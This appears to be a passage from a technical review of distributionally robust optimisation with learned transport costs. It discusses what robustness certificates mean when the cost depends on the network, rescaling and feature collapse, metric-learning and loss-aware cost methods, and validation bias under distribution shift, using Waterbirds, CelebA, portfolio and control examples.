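The combination may also weaken the circularity objection. Jo and colleagues compute distances in the network they are training. As the reweighted groups push that network to rely on the bird, its feature distances should depend more on the bird and less on the background, and so better reflect meaning. If so, a feature-space cost works best after something else has begun to remove the shortcut. This remains a conjecture, because Jo and colleagues did not measure how the feature distances changed during training.

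The hierarchical set still needs group labels, as group DRO does. Algorithms that infer the groups could reduce the labelling work. On the original Waterbirds, Jo and colleagues list two of them, SSA and GIC, at 89.0% and 86.3%, not far below group DRO with known groups. They tested the hierarchical set only with known groups, so it is unclear whether its extra protection would survive errors in the inferred groups.

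## What a learned cost does to guarantees and to model selection

Volpi and colleagues and Jo and colleagues both define the transport cost on features of the network being trained, so every update changes which distributions count as close. This changes what a certificate means. It also makes the transport cost one more thing to choose from data, usually without any data from the distribution shift that matters.

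### What a certificate says

A robustness certificate is an upper bound B on the model's expected loss that holds for every distribution Q with W_c(Q, P) ≤ ρ. If the cost c is fixed, such as squared pixel distance, the modeller can describe this set of distributions before training. Two networks certified at the same ρ are then protected against the same shifts, and the one with the lower B has the better guarantee.

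*Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* uses the standard coverage guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the training data, the ball contains the distribution that produced those data. When it does, the model's true expected loss is no higher than the worst-case loss computed in training. This protects against sampling error, but not against a later shift in the distribution unless the ball's radius is large enough for that too.

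Duality still holds when the cost depends on the model. Once training ends, the network is fixed, so its feature distance is an ordinary transport cost and the dual bound is valid for the ball that this cost defines. But each network has its own ball, so the same radius can mean different protection for different networks. The allowance for sampling error must also grow, because the certificate of Sinha and colleagues holds for every θ at once under a single cost, and here the cost changes with θ. Computing the dual bound on fresh data after training avoids the need for this larger allowance, but radii still cannot be compared across networks.

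### Rescaling and collapse

Multiplying a network's features g(x) by k and dividing the last layer's weights by k leaves the scores w_jᵀg(x) and all the predictions unchanged, but it multiplies the cost ½‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂² by k². The table shows the effect of k = 10 on the earlier bird classifier, where replacing a background had a transport cost of 18, assuming that the classifier's loss bound B holds up to a radius of 0.9.

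| | Original network | Features × 10, last layer ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing one background | 18 | 1,800 |
| Largest radius at which B holds | 0.9 | 90 |
| Share of backgrounds replaceable at that radius | 5% | 5% |

The second certificate looks a hundred times stronger, but both describe the same set of distributions. Without normalisation, the radius has no fixed meaning.

Training with a fixed γ can exploit the same freedom to rescale. If the features grow and the last layer's weights shrink to match, the predictions stay the same but every change the adversary makes has a higher transport cost, so the surrogate falls towards the ordinary loss. The approximate penalty that Volpi and colleagues derive is quadratic in those weights, so dividing them by 10 cuts it to a hundredth.

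Their algorithm does not directly push the network to inflate its features, because it omits the term −γ∇_θc, which would favour weights that move altered images farther from their originals in feature space. The remaining gradient has no component along the rescaling, since rescaling leaves the loss on every image unchanged. Making the gradient exact would therefore introduce an incentive to inflate the features. Weight decay would limit the inflation by penalising large weights in both layers, but the resulting scale would be unrelated to how images differ.

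A different problem is collapse, where the feature map sends every image to the same vector. All images are then at distance zero from each other, so a ball of any radius contains every distribution with the same label shares as the training data. The classifier gives every image the same prediction, so no change to an image can raise the loss, and the certificate holds at every radius. The certificate is true but useless, which is obvious from the high loss. With two equally common classes, the best such classifier has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

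Partial collapse is harder to notice. Suppose an encoder trained on Waterbirds keeps only the background. Swapping one bird for another then has zero cost, and a classifier that uses the background keeps its 95% accuracy however many birds the adversary swaps. The classifier's certificate covers large changes in pixel values, but at a small radius it excludes most of the background changes that would expose the shortcut.

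Blanchet and colleagues rule out both kinds of collapse by requiring different inputs to have different features. The last hidden layer of an image classifier cannot meet this condition. For example, a continuous map from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 128 features must give some different images the same features. The duality theorem still holds without this condition, but the distance between two different distributions can then be zero.

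### Giving the radius a fixed meaning

Freezing the encoder fixes the Wasserstein ball, so every classifier on top of it is trained against the same set of distributions, and training cannot lower the penalty by scaling up the features. However, the scale of a frozen encoder is still arbitrary, so radii are not comparable across encoders. Freezing also preserves any collapse that has already happened.

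Normalising the features removes the arbitrary scale. The modeller can divide them by the typical distance between two random training images, or give each feature vector length 1, as LPIPS does for each layer and position. But dividing all features by the same number does not change their relative costs, so in the bird classifier, replacing the background still costs 900 times as much as changing the bird. Standardising each feature separately makes the two costs equal, but this does not fix the shortcut either, as the earlier example with two features of ±1 showed.

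A bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant converts the feature radius to a pixel distance. If the feature distance is never more than L times the pixel distance, a pixel change of length r has a feature cost of at most ½L²r². The feature ball of radius ρ therefore contains every distribution with the same labels that lies within a pixel W2 distance of √(2ρ)/L from its center. If the original network in the table has L = 1, this distance is √1.8, or about 1.34. The rescaled network then has L = 10 and a radius of 90, which gives the same distance, so rescaling can no longer make a certificate look stronger.

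However, replacing 45% of the backgrounds takes a pixel W2 distance of about 55, by the earlier estimate for an ImageNet-sized photograph. The feature ball may still contain that shift, but the Lipschitz bound does not guarantee it. An upper bound on L also does not prevent collapse, since a constant map has L = 0. A lower bound on how far the features must move would prevent collapse, but it would also make the features change with every change of background, which a feature cost is meant to avoid.

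The most informative remedy is to measure the transport cost of real changes. In the bird classifier, replacing one background costs 18. An even split in Waterbirds requires giving 45% of the images the other background, which takes a radius of 8.1. Changing a bird costs only 0.02, so that radius is 405 times what is needed to change the bird in every image. No classifier that relies on the bird can have a useful certificate at that radius. Listing a few such costs beside the radius lets readers see which shifts the certificate covers, but someone has to know which changes to measure.

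### Choosing the cost from labelled pairs

Blanchet and colleagues choose the transport cost without target data by using metric learning, a family of methods that fit a distance to examples of similar and dissimilar pairs:

1. Collect pairs of nearby training examples with the same label, and pairs with different labels.
2. Find the weighted distance that makes the total squared distance between same-label pairs as small as possible, while keeping the total for different-label pairs at 1 or more.
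3. Use the squared distance as the transport cost, with label changes forbidden.
4. Choose the radius by cross-validation and train the classifier.

Without the constraint in step 2, the best solution would be a distance of zero between all inputs, which is the collapse problem again.

The method is closely related to adaptive regularisation, an extension of ridge regression that gives each coefficient its own penalty, usually a large one for variables that explain little. The transport costs determine these penalties, so metric learning can estimate the penalties from data.

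Blanchet and colleagues tested a learned cost with linear classifiers on six tabular datasets, using 20 to 150 training examples and 200 random splits of each dataset. The learned cost gave a lower average test loss than logistic regression with a lasso penalty on all six. Accuracy was 2.5 to 8.7 percentage points higher on four datasets and lower by about 1 point or less on the other two. The lasso penalty corresponds to a Wasserstein ball with an ∞-norm cost, so the comparison changes the norm as well as the weights. Using a Euclidean cost with equal weights as the baseline would have shown more clearly what the learning contributed.

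Because the splits were random, these gains don't show how the method performs under distribution shift. There is reason to expect trouble if the training data contain a shortcut, because metric learning finds the directions that separate the classes in those data, including shortcuts. Suppose we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature of the earlier dataset, which had a core feature of ±1 and a background of ±3. If step 2 uses all pairs, the solution assigns a high cost to movement along the direction (1, 3) and zero cost to movement at right angles to it. A linear classifier must then have coefficients proportional to (1, 3), as it did under the plain Euclidean cost, and the background supplies 90% of its margin. If the method may only weight the two features separately, the result is worse, because changing the core feature has zero cost and the classifier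 must ignore it.

### Learning the cost from the final loss

More recent methods adjust the cost according to how well the resulting decisions perform. *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization* uses two nested problems. The inner problem is an ordinary Wasserstein problem with a given cost matrix, and the outer problem changes the matrix to reduce the worst-case loss.

If the outer problem is unrestricted, multiplying the matrix by a large number lowers the worst-case loss, because it raises the transport cost of every change and so shrinks the ball. The method therefore penalises any matrix whose ball seems too small to contain the true distribution. Since that distribution is unknown, the method estimates coverage by bootstrapping, or drawing new datasets from the training data with replacement. With 20 resampled datasets and β = 0.1, at least 18 must lie within the radius.

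On average, the learned matrix reduced both the worst-case loss and the loss on the true distribution in 50 simulated portfolio problems and 10 simulated regressions, each repeated on ten datasets. Without the coverage penalty, the ball in the portfolio runs could shrink until it excluded the true distribution. The researchers acknowledge that they have no proof of coverage for the bootstrap version.

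This approach could worsen the problem of shortcuts. Resampled versions of the Waterbirds training set usually contain between about 41 and 71 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the original, so the ball can cover them while allowing very little change of background. Meanwhile, the outer problem raises the transport cost of the changes that most increase the worst-case loss. If the classifier relies on the background, those are changes of background, and the learned ball would then exclude the shift that exposes the shortcut.

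Wu, Ning and Shi (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning*, prove that a Wasserstein ball with a learned metric can cover the true distribution with a guaranteed probability. They study a controller for a linear system with random disturbances, and learn a matrix Λ that reduces the average cost of running the system. Their proof uses the largest singular value σ of Λ, which is the largest factor by which Λ can stretch a vector. If the true distribution is within a Wasserstein distance ε of the data under the Euclidean norm, it is within σε under the norm ‖Λ(x − x′)‖. Setting the ball's radius to σε therefore preserves the original coverage probability.

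This rule also solves the rescaling problem for linear costs, because multiplying Λ by k multiplies the radius by k and leaves the ball unchanged. The modeller can also learn Λ from the same data that define the ball, because whenever the Euclidean ball contains the true distribution, so does the ball for every possible Λ.

In exchange, the learned ball can never be smaller than the Euclidean ball. With Λ = diag(1, 0.1), it reaches as far as the Euclidean ball in the first direction and ten times as far in the second. SAL's weighting instead shrinks the ball when the radius is fixed, so the ball may no longer contain the true distribution.

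The guarantee also weakens quickly with dimension. For ε up to 1 and a dimension m of at least 2, the bound on the probability of missing the true distribution depends on N·ε^m, where N is the number of samples. Halving ε without weakening the bound therefore takes 2^m times as much data. That is 1,024 times as much for the ten-dimensional disturbances in the main experiment, and about 3 × 10³⁸ times as much for 128 image features. This theorem therefore offers no practical guarantee for images, even with a frozen encoder.

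In that experiment, the average operating cost was 862.8 with a Euclidean ball and 46.2 with the learned matrix, while constraint violations stayed at about 8%. A matrix learned from a single starting state gave an operating cost of 84.9, so training over a range of starting states also mattered. Wu, Ning and Shi describe their controller as less conservative. If both controllers used the same ε, the improvement must come from guarding against different disturbances rather than from a smaller ball. The test disturbances had the same distribution as the training disturbances.

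*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) comes closest to a neural network application. A Transformer predicts seven scenarios for the next day's returns on 20 US stocks, and a second network sets the radius for that day. The method allows a learned transport cost, but the experiments use the Euclidean distance, so they test only a learned radius.

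The learned radius averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a fixed radius chosen on validation data. Annualised returns were similar, at 26.3% with the learned radius and 27.5% with the fixed one. One term in the training objective targets a radius that exceeds the forecast error on 90% of days. Without that term, the radius fell to 1.0 and never exceeded the error, and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year.

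Even with the term, the radius exceeded the error on only 75.5% of test days. Guo attributes the shortfall to a penalty on large radii and to choosing settings by investment performance. The penalty is unlikely to be the main cause, because coverage was still 75.3% without it. Another possible cause is a change in the market between the calibration and test periods, since calibration on past data does not guarantee coverage after such a shift.

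| Method | What it learns | Where it was tested | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and colleagues | Cost matrix, from labelled pairs | Linear classifiers | Random splits |
| *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization* | Cost matrix, from worst-case loss | Portfolios and linear regression | Same distribution as training |
| Wu, Ning and Shi | Cost matrix, from operating cost | Linear control and inventory control | Same distribution as training (linear control) |
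| Guo | Radius only | Stock portfolio with a Transformer forecaster | Later period |

None of these experiments trains a neural network against a learned transport cost.

### Validation data that contains the shift

Choosing among candidate costs with a validation set can implicitly use knowledge of the shift. The two classifiers from the first worked example, with coefficients (0.1, 0.3) and (0.917, 0.028), illustrate this when tested on data where each feature has noise with a standard deviation of 1.

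| Transport cost used in training | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy after the backgrounds flip |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Λ = diag(1, 0.1) | 86% | 82% |

Ordinary cross-validation would select the Euclidean cost, because the background is a better predictor than the core feature when backgrounds are not flipped. If modellers go by average accuracy, about 14% of the validation examples must have flipped backgrounds before they would select the weighted cost. Selecting it by worst-group accuracy would require far fewer, provided there are enough flipped examples to measure that accuracy reliably.

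A gain from tuning the cost on target data shows that the family of costs contains a good one for this shift and that someone who has seen the shift can find it, but not that the method would find it from the training data alone. Access to target data can make a large difference. Tuning with labelled target images gave the frozen-feature method of Kim and colleagues an extra 4 points on Waterbirds and 9 on CelebA.

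Trying many costs also produces some apparent gain by luck. The CelebA test set has 180 images of blond men, so an accuracy of 80% on that group has a standard error of about 3 points. If ten equally good costs had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would appear 4 to 5 points better than it was. Scores on the same images are correlated, so the true effect is smaller. A separate test set removes this bias, but not the advantage of having tuned on the right kind of shift.

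For a fair comparison, every method, including ERM and group DRO, needs the same validation data and a similar number of trials. A method presented as needing no knowledge of the shift should also have its cost and radius chosen without examples of that shift. One option is to hold out a training environment, much as SAL sets its weights by comparing losses between environments. Another is to hold out unusual training images, as Jo and colleagues did to choose their radius. Both work only if the held-out data differ from the rest in some of the same ways as the future data will.
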